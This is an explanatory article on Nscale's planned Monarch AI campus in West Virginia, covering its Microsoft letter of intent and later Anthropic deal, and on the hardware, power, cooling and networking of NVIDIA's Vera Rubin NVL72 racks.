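# The Monarch AI campus in West Virginia as a flagship site for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems

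## What was announced for the Monarch campus in March 2026?

The Monarch Compute Campus is a data centre site that the British company Nscale plans to build near Point Pleasant, in Mason County, West Virginia. Nscale announced the project on 16 March 2026 at GTC, the chip maker NVIDIA's annual conference, in San Jose, California. Nscale (2026) reported a letter of intent to supply Microsoft with 1.35 gigawatts of AI computing and described the campus as "a global flagship deployment" of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems. Each system is a rack, or tall equipment cabinet, in which 72 GPUs (the processors that do most AI calculation) and 36 CPUs work as one machine. The site would follow NVIDIA's DSX reference design, which provides guidance and software for designing, building and running a data centre full of these racks.

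Microsoft, the customer in the March 2026 announcement, withdrew over the summer. Capelouto (2026), in *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would pay $45 billion to use the first of three buildings, about 460 megawatts. Most of the figures that people still quote for Monarch, those for its size, hardware and timetable, date from the March announcement.

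### Nscale and what it sells

Nscale is a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips in data centres it runs. Its biggest customers are technology companies that need more capacity than they have. In April 2026, for example, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 additional Vera Rubin chips at Narvik in northern Norway, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Nscale is also to provide Microsoft with roughly 104,000 GPUs of an earlier NVIDIA generation at a Texas campus of about 240 megawatts that it leases from Ionic Digital, according to Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* (2026).

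A neocloud sells the use of working chips, along with the power, cooling, networking and staff that keep them running, and may or may not own the building. At Monarch, Nscale meant to own nearly everything. The newsletter measuredai estimated in *Microsoft's Monarch Option* that servers for about a gigawatt of computing would cost roughly $50 billion, which Nscale would spend and then recover from Microsoft's payments over several years. According to measuredai, Nscale would also own and operate the gas plant and the buildings, and Microsoft would just buy the computing.

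That was a very large undertaking for such a young company. Nscale took its present name only in May 2024, after spinning out of the Australian company Arkon Energy, and had revenue of $33.0 million in 2025, according to the prospectus it filed in September, as reported in Rijo's *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026). But a week before the Monarch announcement, it had closed a $2 billion funding round at a valuation of $14.6 billion, with NVIDIA among the investors, according to The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026).

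The March release makes Nscale look more established than it was by crediting it with a "current capacity of over 1GW", which The Next Web repeated as operational capacity. Nscale's revenue was too low for that much capacity to have been operating. Tech.eu's *Nscale snaps up major US data centre site* values the company's Texas contract with Microsoft at up to $14 billion. Even if that sum paid for a full gigawatt for ten years, it would come to $1.4 billion a year, over forty times Nscale's total 2025 revenue. Most of the gigawatt must have been sites and contracts for which machines had not yet been installed.

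### The purchase of the site

Nscale had no claim on the Monarch land until that week. A second Nscale release (2026) announced an agreement to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), the company developing the campus. AIPCorp's staff would form the core of a new energy division in Houston. AIPCorp's *American Intelligence & Power Corporation Signs Agreement to be Acquired by Nscale* (2026) calls this a definitive agreement, the usual term for a binding contract of sale, though the parties still had to complete the sale.

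Aker, a Norwegian investment company and one of Nscale's largest shareholders, had to inform the Oslo stock exchange of the purchase, and its wording is the most exact of any published that day. According to Aker's *Nscale to acquire American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026), AIPCorp "holds rights to acquire" 2,250 acres (about 9.1 square kilometres), so Nscale was buying a company that could buy the land. Nscale would pay in cash and shares. Nscale gave the area as "up to 2,250 acres", AIPCorp left out "up to", and Tech.eu reported that AIPCorp owned the campus outright.

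AIPCorp was seven weeks old, having been formed on 28 January 2026, The Information reported. It brought together the investment firm 8090 Industries and the developer Fidelis New Energy, which had been working on the site since 2021, according to AIPCorp. 8090 Industries had also invested in Nscale, co-leading its $2 billion round with Aker, so it had a financial interest on both sides of the sale. The price may still have been fair, but it is weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid. The reported interest of Amazon and Meta in buying the site, which Tech.eu relayed from The Information, is better evidence of its appeal.

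One attraction of the site was a 2025 West Virginia law, House Bill 2014, which set up a framework for certified microgrids serving large data centres. A microgrid is a local power system that can run without the public grid. Nscale advertised Monarch as the first state-certified AI microgrid in the United States. The certificate is a permission, not evidence of a working power plant, and measuredai described the site as greenfield, or undeveloped. The plan was to install two gigawatts of Caterpillar gas generators by the first half of 2028 and to reach about eight gigawatts by 2031.

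### The terms offered to Microsoft

The summary at the top of Nscale's main release describes a letter of intent for "up to 1.35GW", while the headline and body text give 1.35 gigawatts without "up to". A much smaller order would also satisfy "up to 1.35GW", so the safer reading is that 1.35 gigawatts was the most Microsoft was considering in this letter.

Delivery was to come in "multiple tranches beginning in late 2027". Nscale did not give the number or size of these instalments or a date for the last one, so it did not commit to delivering the full 1.35 gigawatts in 2027. A single hall of racks running that December would have met the schedule. The later division into three buildings gives some idea of the size of the instalments. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale's $45bn AI compute contract* put Anthropic's building at roughly a third of the first phase.

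The commercial structure combined "an initial multi-year compute services term" with a long-term data centre lease. Under a compute service, the customer pays to use machines that the provider owns and maintains. A lease gives the customer the building, or space in it, usually for much longer than one generation of chips stays competitive. Nscale did not explain how the two would fit together. The word "initial" suggests that Microsoft would first rent Nscale's Vera Rubin racks and then keep the powered building for later hardware, perhaps its own. This is an inference, and it is hard to test without a price or a number of years for either part.

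The headline of Nscale's release assigns all 1.35 gigawatts to Vera Rubin NVL72, but the body refers to Vera Rubin NVL72 GPUs "and future technologies". That flexibility makes sense for a project delivered in stages, because NVIDIA brings out new systems quickly and a customer taking delivery in 2029 would be unlikely to want the 2027 model. It also means that readers can't work out a firm count of Vera Rubin racks from the release. In its notice, Aker gave a figure of around 430,000 GPUs for the letter, which Nscale left out of its release.

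### What a letter of intent commits a party to

A letter of intent is a signed statement of what two parties plan to agree. Companies typically sign one when they have settled the outline of a deal and want to show it to banks, suppliers or officials before the lawyers finish the contract. Such letters are generally not legally binding, as BeBeez's *Nscale acquires 8GW Monarch Compute Campus* (2026) noted, and measuredai described Microsoft's letter as non-binding. The parties do sometimes bind themselves on side matters, such as confidentiality or a period in which the seller will not negotiate with anyone else. Microsoft's letter did not oblige it to take any racks or oblige Nscale to build any for it.

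The two companies had signed a firmer document before. In September 2025, Aker (2025) announced "a binding five-year customer agreement" with Microsoft for the Narvik site. The parties called that contract binding, but in March 2026 they wrote "letter of intent" and "collaboration".

The rest of the March release is worded less carefully. It states without conditions that Nscale "will construct and operate" the data centres and that the deployment "will be delivered" in tranches. Some press coverage went further, with Tech.eu reporting a deal under which Microsoft "will rent" the servers. But the term "letter of intent" meant that Microsoft could leave, so anyone who took the announcement for a sale would have been surprised by the summer. As measuredai pointed out, the whole first phase depended on that one customer.

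The letter still had some value, since Microsoft let Nscale use its name and Jon Tinter, Microsoft's president of business development and ventures, supplied a quotation. The quotation commits Microsoft to very little, though. It describes a company that blends "owned datacenters, leased facilities, and strategic collaborations", so Microsoft has several other ways to get the same capacity.

### Watts, megawatts and gigawatts

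The industry measures AI data centres by electric power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A watt is one joule of energy per second, and an electric kettle draws about two thousand watts, or two kilowatts. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. A million American homes together draw roughly 1.35 gigawatts on average.

The trouble is that one data centre has several different power figures, all of them correct. Take an invented one with ten racks of computers:

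- The racks, together with the networking and storage equipment, draw 1 megawatt. This is the *IT load*, the part that does the computing.
- On the hottest afternoon of the year, pumps, fans and electrical losses add 0.2 megawatts. The whole site then draws 1.2 megawatts, which is its *site peak demand*.
- The site has no grid connection, so its owner buys five generators of 0.4 megawatts each. Three can carry the peak. The fourth covers for a breakdown and the fifth for maintenance. Their combined rating, 2 megawatts, is the *installed generation*.

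The owner could truthfully advertise a 1-megawatt, a 1.2-megawatt or a 2-megawatt data centre, and the number of computers would be the same in each case. The figures announced for Monarch mix these quantities:

| Figure | Wording in March 2026 | What it most likely measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 GW | "AI compute capacity" (Nscale) | IT load, though Nscale did not define it |
| 2 GW by the first half of 2028 | "power generation" (Nscale) | Installed generation |
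| 8 GW by 2031 | "power generation" (Aker); "total power draw" (Nscale) | Installed generation in one wording, site peak demand in the other |

The first row matters most. If 1.35 gigawatts is IT load, all of it goes to computing equipment. If it is site peak demand, and cooling and losses take the same share as in the invented example, only about 1.13 gigawatts is left for the computers. The difference of about 225 megawatts is roughly half the capacity of the building that Anthropic is taking. The phrase "AI compute capacity" suggests IT load but doesn't confirm it.

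Mixing up the rows leads to larger errors. The Information wrote that Nscale would have 2 gigawatts of *computing* power online by the first half of 2028. Nscale had promised 2 gigawatts of generation, and the letter to Microsoft covered at most about two thirds of that. The eight gigawatts in many headlines about Monarch are an ambition for the power plant. In March, no customer had signed even a letter for anything beyond the first 1.35 gigawatts.

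### Who called it a flagship

The word "flagship" in the March announcements is Nscale's. It appears three times in the main release, with slightly different meanings. In the headline it describes the campus ("Flagship AI Factory Campus"), in the opening sentence it describes the global deployment, and in the summary it describes Nscale itself, as NVIDIA's "Global Flagship Deployment Partner". ("AI factory" is NVIDIA's name for a data centre devoted to AI.) The Next Web also reported Nscale's more specific description, that this would be the first large-scale commercial rollout of the DSX design for Vera Rubin.

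NVIDIA introduced that design in its own release the same day. One sentence of the release covers West Virginia, saying that Nscale and Caterpillar were using the design to build a multi-gigawatt site, "one of the largest AI factories in the world" (NVIDIA, 2026). This ranks Monarch by size but does not single it out as NVIDIA's showcase. The release also names Nscale as one of thirteen companies contributing to the design and describes what several of the others are building with it. Nico Caprez, the NVIDIA vice president quoted in Nscale's release, called the project "large-scale" and did not use the word "flagship" either.

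Nscale had the most to gain from the stronger word. It was preparing to go public, and The Information reports that 8090 Industries had told prospective investors this could happen by September. The same article cites documents Goldman Sachs prepared for Nscale's fundraising, which forecast that revenue would rise from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $30 billion in 2027 if the AIPCorp purchase went through. That forecast is hard to reconcile with a site whose first systems were due only in late 2027. The 2026 figure also looks too high, since Rijo gives actual revenue for the first half of that year as $140.6 million. Microsoft's name and a special standing with NVIDIA were valuable to a company presenting such a forecast to investors, whether or not a contract followed.

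NVIDIA sells the chips and owns part of Nscale, so it would profit from Monarch as both a supplier and a shareholder. It had also just published a guide to building very large data centres, and a multi-gigawatt site that promised to follow the guide was good publicity. NVIDIA had these reasons to support Monarch whether or not it ranked the site above those of its other customers, who buy the same racks.

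## What is a Vera Rubin NVL72 system, and how does it work?

In a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, the 36 Vera CPUs organise the work and supply data to the 72 Rubin GPUs. NVLink, a network inside the rack, is fast enough for all 72 GPUs to share one large model. At its highest power setting the rack draws 227 kilowatts, about as much as 170 American homes.

The system replaces the GB300 NVL72, which has the same number of GPUs and CPUs in much the same layout. The GB300 belongs to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, as does the older and slower GB200. In its best-known claims for Vera Rubin, NVIDIA compares it with the GB200 rather than the GB300.

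### The Rubin GPU

Chip factories print circuits by projecting light onto silicon, and their equipment can expose only an area roughly the size of a large postage stamp at a time. NVIDIA gets around this limit by putting two chips of nearly the maximum size in one package, along with smaller chips for communication and eight stacks of memory. NVIDIA calls the whole package a Rubin GPU. It has 336 billion transistors, 60% more than its Blackwell predecessor, according to *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

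Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, called HBM4, and the memory's speed matters as much as its size. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The GPUs have to read weights from memory again for every new token. At NVIDIA's current figure of 19.2 terabytes per second, a Rubin GPU can read its whole memory in 15 milliseconds.

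A chip's arithmetic speed depends on how many bits represent each number. Sixteen-bit numbers are precise but take up more space. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, allows only sixteen values per number and adds a scaling factor for each small group of numbers to recover some of the lost range. A model's weights then take up slightly more than a quarter of the space they need at 16 bits, and the chip can process more of them at once. NVIDIA states the resulting speeds in petaflops. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

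The main speed figure can be rebuilt from the details that Chu and colleagues give. A Rubin GPU has 224 computing units. Each can do 32,768 four-bit multiplications, with an addition after each one, in a single tick of a clock that runs at 2.38 billion ticks per second. Counting the multiplication and the addition separately:

224 × 32,768 × 2 × 2.38 billion ≈ 35 petaflops

The GPU in a GB200 has 160 units of half that width and a slower clock, and reaches 10 petaflops. The new chip is therefore 3.5 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. It is only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, because NVIDIA did not widen the circuits for 16-bit numbers. A customer whose software still relies on 16-bit numbers would gain much less from the new hardware.

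NVIDIA also advertises 50 petaflops for *inference*, running a finished model rather than training one. The extra speed comes from *sparsity*, which means skipping multiplications by zero because they add nothing to a sum. Earlier NVIDIA chips could do this only if programmers forced half the numbers to zero in a fixed pattern. That hurt accuracy, and programmers mostly ignored the feature.

Sources disagree about how well the new version works. In February 2026, Chu and colleagues described hardware that finds zeros automatically and leaves all other numbers unchanged. But ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference in August, describes a feature that also skips values *near* zero and that operators switch on themselves. Skipping small values changes the answer slightly. NVIDIA showed test scores that barely changed, while Chu and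 colleagues wrote that many engineers were sceptical and that the 50 petaflops might be "purely marketing". The 35-petaflop figure is safer for planning.

### From the CPU to the compute tray

The Vera CPU has 88 NVIDIA-designed cores and up to 1.5 terabytes of memory. Each Grace CPU in a GB300 rack has 72 cores and 480 gigabytes, according to Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*. Vera runs the ordinary software around a model, which increasingly includes the programs that AI agents use. Its memory is about sixteen times slower than a Rubin GPU's, but there is more of it, so it can hold data that the GPUs don't need immediately.

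A Vera Rubin Superchip is a circuit board that holds one Vera CPU and two Rubin GPUs. Two of these boards fit into a *compute tray*, a flat metal box less than five centimetres high, so each tray has four GPUs and two CPUs. The front half of the tray holds storage, power conversion and the eight network cards that connect it to other racks.

The biggest mechanical change is in the tray. In the GB200 and GB300, cables ran between the boards, and Chu and colleagues describe them as the major point of failure in assembly. The Vera Rubin tray replaces them with an upright circuit board across the middle, which the other parts plug into from both sides. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in January 2026 that this had cut tray assembly time from two hours to five minutes. The new circuit boards need more expensive materials, but Chu and colleagues expect the savings in assembly to outweigh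 the added cost.

### The switches and the complete rack

A rack holds eighteen compute trays and nine switch trays. Each switch tray has four NVLink 6 switch chips, which pass data between GPUs, for a total of 36 switch chips per rack. Every GPU has 36 links and every switch chip has 72 ports, which allows one link from each GPU to each switch chip. Data can then travel between any two GPUs through a single switch chip.

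The links run over copper cables. A Blackwell rack already has about five thousand of them at its back, and Chu and colleagues report that they caused reliability problems. Doubling the speed in the usual way would have required ten thousand, so NVIDIA instead sends signals in both directions at once over the same pair of wires. Each end receives a mixture of its own outgoing signal and the incoming one, and subtracts a copy of its own to recover the incoming signal. The timing must be very exact because a small delay in that copy can make the link fail.

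Power enters the rack through four 110-kilowatt shelves, according to GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. The shelves convert the building's alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a copper bar that runs up the rack. At that voltage, 227 kilowatts requires about 4,500 amperes, and the bar needs its own liquid cooling.

A drawback of joining so many GPUs is that a fault can affect all of them. Independent eight-GPU servers, which NVIDIA also offers with Rubin chips, are easier to allocate, expand and service separately, according to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi. NVIDIA has tried to reduce the problem. According to its June 2026 datasheet, technicians can replace a switch tray while the rack keeps running, and the GPUs can check their own health during normal work. ServeTheHome reports that such checks took a tray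 out of service for hours on the previous generation.

According to the datasheet, the rack can also operate as one protected environment, covering the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them, and provide the customer with cryptographic proof that the protection is on. This is meant to keep models and data private even from the hardware's operator, which would matter at a site like Monarch, where the customer's models run on another company's machines.

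### Why NVL144 became NVL72

In March 2025, NVIDIA announced this machine under the name Vera Rubin NVL144. Huang had decided to count chips instead of packages, and 72 packages with two large chips each make 144. Blackwell GPUs also contain two large chips, so the higher number made it look as if the GPU count had doubled. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing hardware, observed that both generations have the same number of GPUs.

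NVIDIA went back to counting GPUs by package in late December 2025, just before the formal launch at the CES trade show in January, according to Chu and colleagues. In a note added to an older article, NVIDIA called this a branding change. A count of "GPUs" in a 2025 document may therefore be twice what it would be today.

### The specification, and what changed in 2026

The first two columns below come from NVIDIA's specification page as of November 2026. Most of the GB300 figures come from Lenovo Press. The 8-bit and 16-bit figures are half of Lenovo's because Lenovo's include sparsity and NVIDIA's do not. The GB300's 4-bit training speed follows from the analysis by Chu and colleagues.

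| | One Rubin GPU | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | One GB300 GPU | Gain per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory size | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 288 GB | none |
| Memory bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s | 7.7 TB/s | 2.5× |
| NVFP4 inference, with sparsity | 50 petaflops | 3,600 petaflops | 18 petaflops | 2.8× |
| NVFP4 training, no sparsity | 35 petaflops | 2,520 petaflops | 15 petaflops | 2.3× |
| 8-bit, no sparsity | 17.5 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops | 4.5 petaflops | 3.9× |
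| 16-bit, no sparsity | 4 petaflops | 288 petaflops | 2.25 petaflops | 1.8× |
| NVLink bandwidth | 3 TB/s | 216 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.7× |

The arithmetic speeds have held steady since the launch, but the two bandwidth figures have changed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave the same 50 and 35 petaflops in January. NVIDIA first planned on 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth per GPU, raised that to 22 by January 2026, still listed 22 in the June datasheet, and now lists 19.2. NVIDIA has also cut NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU to 3. It was still presenting the higher NVLink figure in August, so it made that cut when the racks were already going into production.

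Chu and colleagues predicted the cut to memory bandwidth in February. They wrote that memory makers were struggling to reach the speed NVIDIA wanted, which was well above the industry standard for HBM4, and that early shipments would probably run at about 20 terabytes per second. The specification page gives no reason for the NVLink cut. Listed memory bandwidth is now 13% lower than in June, and listed NVLink bandwidth is 17% lower.

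CPU memory may also be reduced. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* cites an industry analysis saying that racks may ship with 96-gigabyte memory modules. With eight modules per CPU, a rack would have about 28 terabytes instead of the advertised 54. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but it now lists "up to" 54 terabytes on its page. Nscale's advertised total of 75 terabytes of GPU and CPU memory assumes the full 54.

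### Why 72 GPUs on one network matter

Almost every leading AI model today is a *mixture of experts*, according to NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. Each layer of such a model contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but all the experts still have to be in memory, and the token's data have to travel to whichever GPUs hold the experts being used.

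Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights and 60 layers, each with 504 experts. Each of the rack's 72 GPUs then holds seven experts from every layer. For each token, the model uses eight experts per layer and about 50 billion weights in total.

Each weight takes four bits, or half a byte, so the weights need 1 terabyte. The scaling factors bring the total to about 1.1 terabytes, just over 5% of the rack's 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory.

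A model keeps a record of every earlier token in the conversation while it generates text. If the record takes 100 kilobytes per token and the software needs 2 terabytes of working space, the remaining 17.6 terabytes can hold 440 conversations of 400,000 tokens each. An AI agent can reach that length when it works through a large collection of files.

The same model would have room for far fewer long conversations on eight-GPU servers. One server has 2.3 terabytes of memory, and a full copy of the weights takes up half of it. After a proportional share is set aside for working space, the rest holds about 24 long conversations. Nine such servers have the same 72 GPUs as the rack, but they hold nine copies of the weights and only about 215 conversations.

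To write the next token for all 440 users, the GPUs have to read nearly everything in their memory, about 18.7 terabytes. At the rack's full memory bandwidth this takes 13.5 milliseconds, so each user gets at most 74 tokens per second. A GB300 rack has the same amount of memory but would need 34 milliseconds, which limits each user to about 30 tokens per second. Real systems are slower than these limits, and some models avoid reading the whole record for each token, but the ratio between the two racks shows why NVIDIA pressed its suppliers for faster memory.

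Suppose a token's data consist of 8,192 numbers. Each layer sends them to eight experts at one byte per number and gets the results back at two bytes per number, for a total of 197 kilobytes of traffic. Over 60 layers, that comes to about 12 megabytes per token.

This traffic is a light load for NVLink while the model is writing. At 440 users and 74 tokens per second each, it totals about 0.4 terabytes per second, and the rack can move 108 terabytes per second in each direction. Delay is the harder problem. Each token needs 120 exchanges, one out and one back for every layer, and each exchange must finish before the next can start. To give a user 300 tokens per second, the rack must complete each exchange and its calculation in 28 microseconds. NVIDIA has therefore shortened the handshake between GPUs. On Blackwell, the sender had to set a flag once its data had arrived, and the receiver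 kept checking for that flag. ServeTheHome reports that a Rubin GPU instead counts the pieces of data as they arrive.

Reading a long prompt is different because the model can process thousands of tokens at once. At 40% of its peak 4-bit speed, the rack could do the arithmetic for about ten million prompt tokens per second. NVLink could carry the traffic for about nine million, so NVLink would be the limit, and the recent cut to its bandwidth would be noticeable. If the experts were spread over nine servers with eight GPUs each, most of the traffic would use the slower network between servers, and the limit would drop to roughly 0.7 million tokens per second.

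A model that fits comfortably on eight GPUs gains little from connecting 64 more. The NVL72 suits the largest models and the longest conversations, which are presumably what a developer like Anthropic would want it for.

### Power settings

NVIDIA offers two standard power settings. At MaxP, the higher one, each GPU can draw up to 2,300 watts, and NVIDIA's documentation lists the rack at 227 kilowatts. MaxQ, which is designed to get the most work per watt, limits each GPU to 1,800 watts, and the technical blog Manish AI puts the rack at 187 kilowatts. The two rack figures are consistent, since a reduction of 500 watts for each of 72 GPUs accounts for 36 of the 40 kilowatts between them.

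Both settings use the same hardware, and operators can switch between them in software or choose their own limit below 2,300 watts. Chu and colleagues write that MaxP raises the rack's power by about 20% while performance rises by much less. A site short of electricity would therefore usually do better to run more racks at the lower setting. NVIDIA's documents also mention MaxLPS, a method of sharing power across a whole site that is part of the DSX design.

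The GB300 rack is rated at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155, according to Lenovo Press. Vera Rubin needs about 40% more power per rack at MaxQ and nearly 70% more at MaxP. Most of a Vera Rubin rack's power goes to the 36 boards that carry the GPUs and CPUs. Each board can draw 4,800 watts, for a total of 173 kilowatts, which leaves about 54 kilowatts for switches, network cards and conversion losses.

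These ratings are planning figures, and the actual power draw varies with the workload. It is especially uneven during training, because thousands of GPUs calculate together, then pause to exchange results. Capacitors in the rack reduce these swings by storing a little energy and releasing it quickly. NVIDIA reports that they lower peak draw by 13% when the rack is training a language model. Smaller swings would be very useful at a campus that has its own power plant and no grid to help absorb them.

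### Liquid cooling and warm water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. In a Vera Rubin NVL72, liquid carries all of that heat away, and the trays have no fans. The liquid flows through channels a tenth of a millimetre apart in metal plates that sit on the chips. In a GB300 rack, air removes about 10% of the heat, so the data hall also needs a cooling system for the air.

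NVIDIA allows the liquid to enter the rack at up to 45°C. Outdoor air is cooler than that in most places, so simple outdoor radiators can often cool the liquid without chillers, the refrigeration machines that use much of a data centre's cooling power. Lenovo Press gives the same limit for the GB300, so the temperature was not the breakthrough many investors took it for when Huang presented it in January. Chu and colleagues point out that most operators of Blackwell systems nevertheless design for 20 to 30°C. The new element is that the whole rack can run on warm liquid, so no part of it needs cold air.

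Liquid that enters the rack warm has to flow faster because it can absorb less heat before it gets too hot. Chu and colleagues expect the liquid to leave the rack at no more than about 65°C. If water enters at 45°C, removing 227 kilowatts then takes about 2.7 litres per second per rack. The equipment maker Supermicro plans for the full load in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, with 227 kilowatts of cooling capacity per rack.

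### A tenth of the cost, a quarter of the GPUs

NVIDIA claims that the rack can run a model at a tenth of the cost per token and train one with a quarter of the GPUs. Both comparisons are with the GB200 rather than the newer GB300, which is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 in 4-bit arithmetic without sparsity.

The cost claim is based on one model, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot, with prompts of about 32,000 tokens and answers of about 8,000. NVIDIA also claims up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. The hardware alone does not explain gains of that size. Per kilowatt, a Vera Rubin rack has 1.4 to 1.7 times the 4-bit training speed of a GB300 rack and 1.5 to 1.8 times the memory bandwidth. Even when the comparison is with the GB200 and counts sparsity only for Vera Rubin, the advantage in arithmetic per kilowatt is less than fourfold.

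The rest probably comes from the response speed NVIDIA chose for the comparison. A rack produces the most output when it serves many users at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them. To answer each user faster, the operator has to serve fewer users at a time, which lowers total output. The older machine reaches its speed limit first, and its output near that limit is almost zero, so the ratio between the two machines can become very large. NVIDIA's cost chart covers response times of 20 to 40 seconds. If that is the time for a whole answer, each user receives 200 to 400 tokens per second, far faster than anyone can read. Software agents can use that speed, but customers with less urgent work would probably save less.

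Chu and colleagues estimated that a Vera Rubin system costs about 45% more per GPU than a GB300. If hardware makes up most of the cost, each Rubin GPU would have to produce more than fourteen times as many tokens as a GB300 GPU to cut the cost per token to a tenth.

NVIDIA labels the training claim a projection, which assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. This claim is much closer to what the hardware could deliver, since a Rubin GPU has 3.5 times the 4-bit speed of a GB200 GPU, and faster memory and links could plausibly supply the rest. The saving in electricity would be smaller than the saving in GPUs. Chu and colleagues give 120 to 140 kilowatts for a Blackwell rack, so a quarter as many Vera Rubin racks would still use between a third and a half of the power of the Blackwell racks they replaced. The power saving is the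 more useful number for a campus whose size is set in gigawatts. NVIDIA has kept both claims on its page since it lowered the bandwidth figures.

The first results from a test designed outside NVIDIA are even more favourable. At the August conference, NVIDIA presented its scores on a SemiAnalysis benchmark that imitates the work of AI agents, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro with more than 140,000 tokens of context. Vera Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300, and the ratio rose to as much as thirty at higher speeds per user, which fits the explanation above. However, NVIDIA chose which results to show, and they come from the kind of work that suits the new rack best.

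In January, the technical blog *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) predicted a far smaller speedup for ordinary use, estimating that most programs would run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on a GB300 rack if nobody tuned them for the new machine. This was a guess from the specifications, made before NVIDIA lowered the bandwidth figures. It matches the table's gains for 16-bit arithmetic and NVLink, but is below those for memory bandwidth and for 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. A large AI developer would tune its software heavily and should get a larger speedup, though how much larger will depend on how fast its users need their answers.

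## What connects and supports thousands of these racks?

One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack can run a very large model, but training such a model takes many racks. The model in NVIDIA's training claim has 10 trillion weights and learns from 100 trillion tokens in a month. If it uses 500 billion of those weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per weight used, the whole run needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of its 4-bit training speed, one rack would need more than nine years, so finishing in a month would take about 112 racks, or 8,064 GPUs.

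A single rack also could not hold all the values needed for training. Along with each weight, the GPUs store a pending correction and running averages of earlier corrections. In a common set-up, this takes 16 bytes per weight, or 160 terabytes for 10 trillion weights, which is nearly eight times the GPU memory of a rack.

If 16 racks share one copy of the model, 112 racks hold seven copies. Each copy processes different text and calculates how its weights should change. All seven then average their changes before the next step to keep the copies from diverging. At two bytes per weight, every GPU must send about 30 gigabytes and receive as much. With 50 million tokens per step, a step takes about 1.3 seconds of arithmetic, and the exchange happens two million times in the month.

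NVLink could move those 30 gigabytes in 0.02 seconds, but it only connects GPUs within a rack. The network between racks takes 0.15 seconds, about a tenth of the step. Programmers hide most of that time by starting the exchange before the arithmetic is finished. The delay from a faulty cable is harder to hide, because one slow connection can keep thousands of GPUs waiting.

### The path from one rack to another

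Data leaving the rack first crosses the compute tray to a ConnectX-9 network card. A tray's eight cards give each of its four GPUs 1.6 terabits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). Network speeds are usually given in bits and cover one direction, while NVIDIA's figure for NVLink, 3 terabytes per second, is in bytes and adds both directions together. Measured in bytes in one direction, NVLink carries 1.5 terabytes per second, 7.5 times the cards' 0.2. *Supermicro unveils blueprints for giant AI data centres* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the network's speed as 1.6 terabytes per second, which is eight times too high if it refers to one GPU.

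From the card, the data travel to a *leaf* switch, which serves a group of GPUs, then to a *spine* switch, which connects the leaf switches. Another leaf switch sends them to a network card in the destination rack, which passes them to the GPU. In the GB200 version of this design, all traffic between racks crosses the spine, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*. Data moving between racks therefore pass through three switches, compared with one NVLink switch chip inside the rack.

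| Connection | Bandwidth in one direction |
|---|---|
| NVLink, per GPU | 1.5 TB/s |
| Two ConnectX-9 cards, per GPU | 0.2 TB/s |
| Leaf to spine, per GPU | 0.2 TB/s, if as much capacity leads up as comes in |
| BlueField-4 link to storage, per tray of four GPUs | 0.1 TB/s |

NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes networks for Rubin servers with eight GPUs each. The largest it lists connects 9,216 GPUs with 128 leaf switches, 64 spine switches and 18,432 cables. Each GPU has one 800-gigabit connection, half of what a GPU in an NVL72 gets. Every leaf switch has 72 cables to GPUs and 72 to the spine, so the spine is not a bottleneck.

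Those switches each have 144 connections in use, which also limits the network's size. At most 144 leaf switches can reach every spine switch, for a total of 10,368 GPUs. A larger network needs a third layer of switches or a different arrangement. One option is to split each GPU's connection into 200-gigabit lanes and send each lane through a separate network. NVIDIA's Spectrum-6 switch chip has 512 such lanes, enough for two layers to connect 131,072 GPUs. That is a little under a third of the roughly 430,000 that Aker gave for the Microsoft letter.

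NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* also limits the fibre on these links to 500 metres. It therefore puts the spine in the middle of the site, and suggests an H-shaped building where a long one would exceed the limit.

Customers can choose Spectrum-X Ethernet or Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* lists both at 800 gigabits per second. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, and its switches can add numbers together as data passes through them, which reduces traffic when copies of a model average their changes. Spectrum-X is data centre Ethernet that NVIDIA has adapted to spread AI traffic evenly over many paths.

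### Switches with built-in optics

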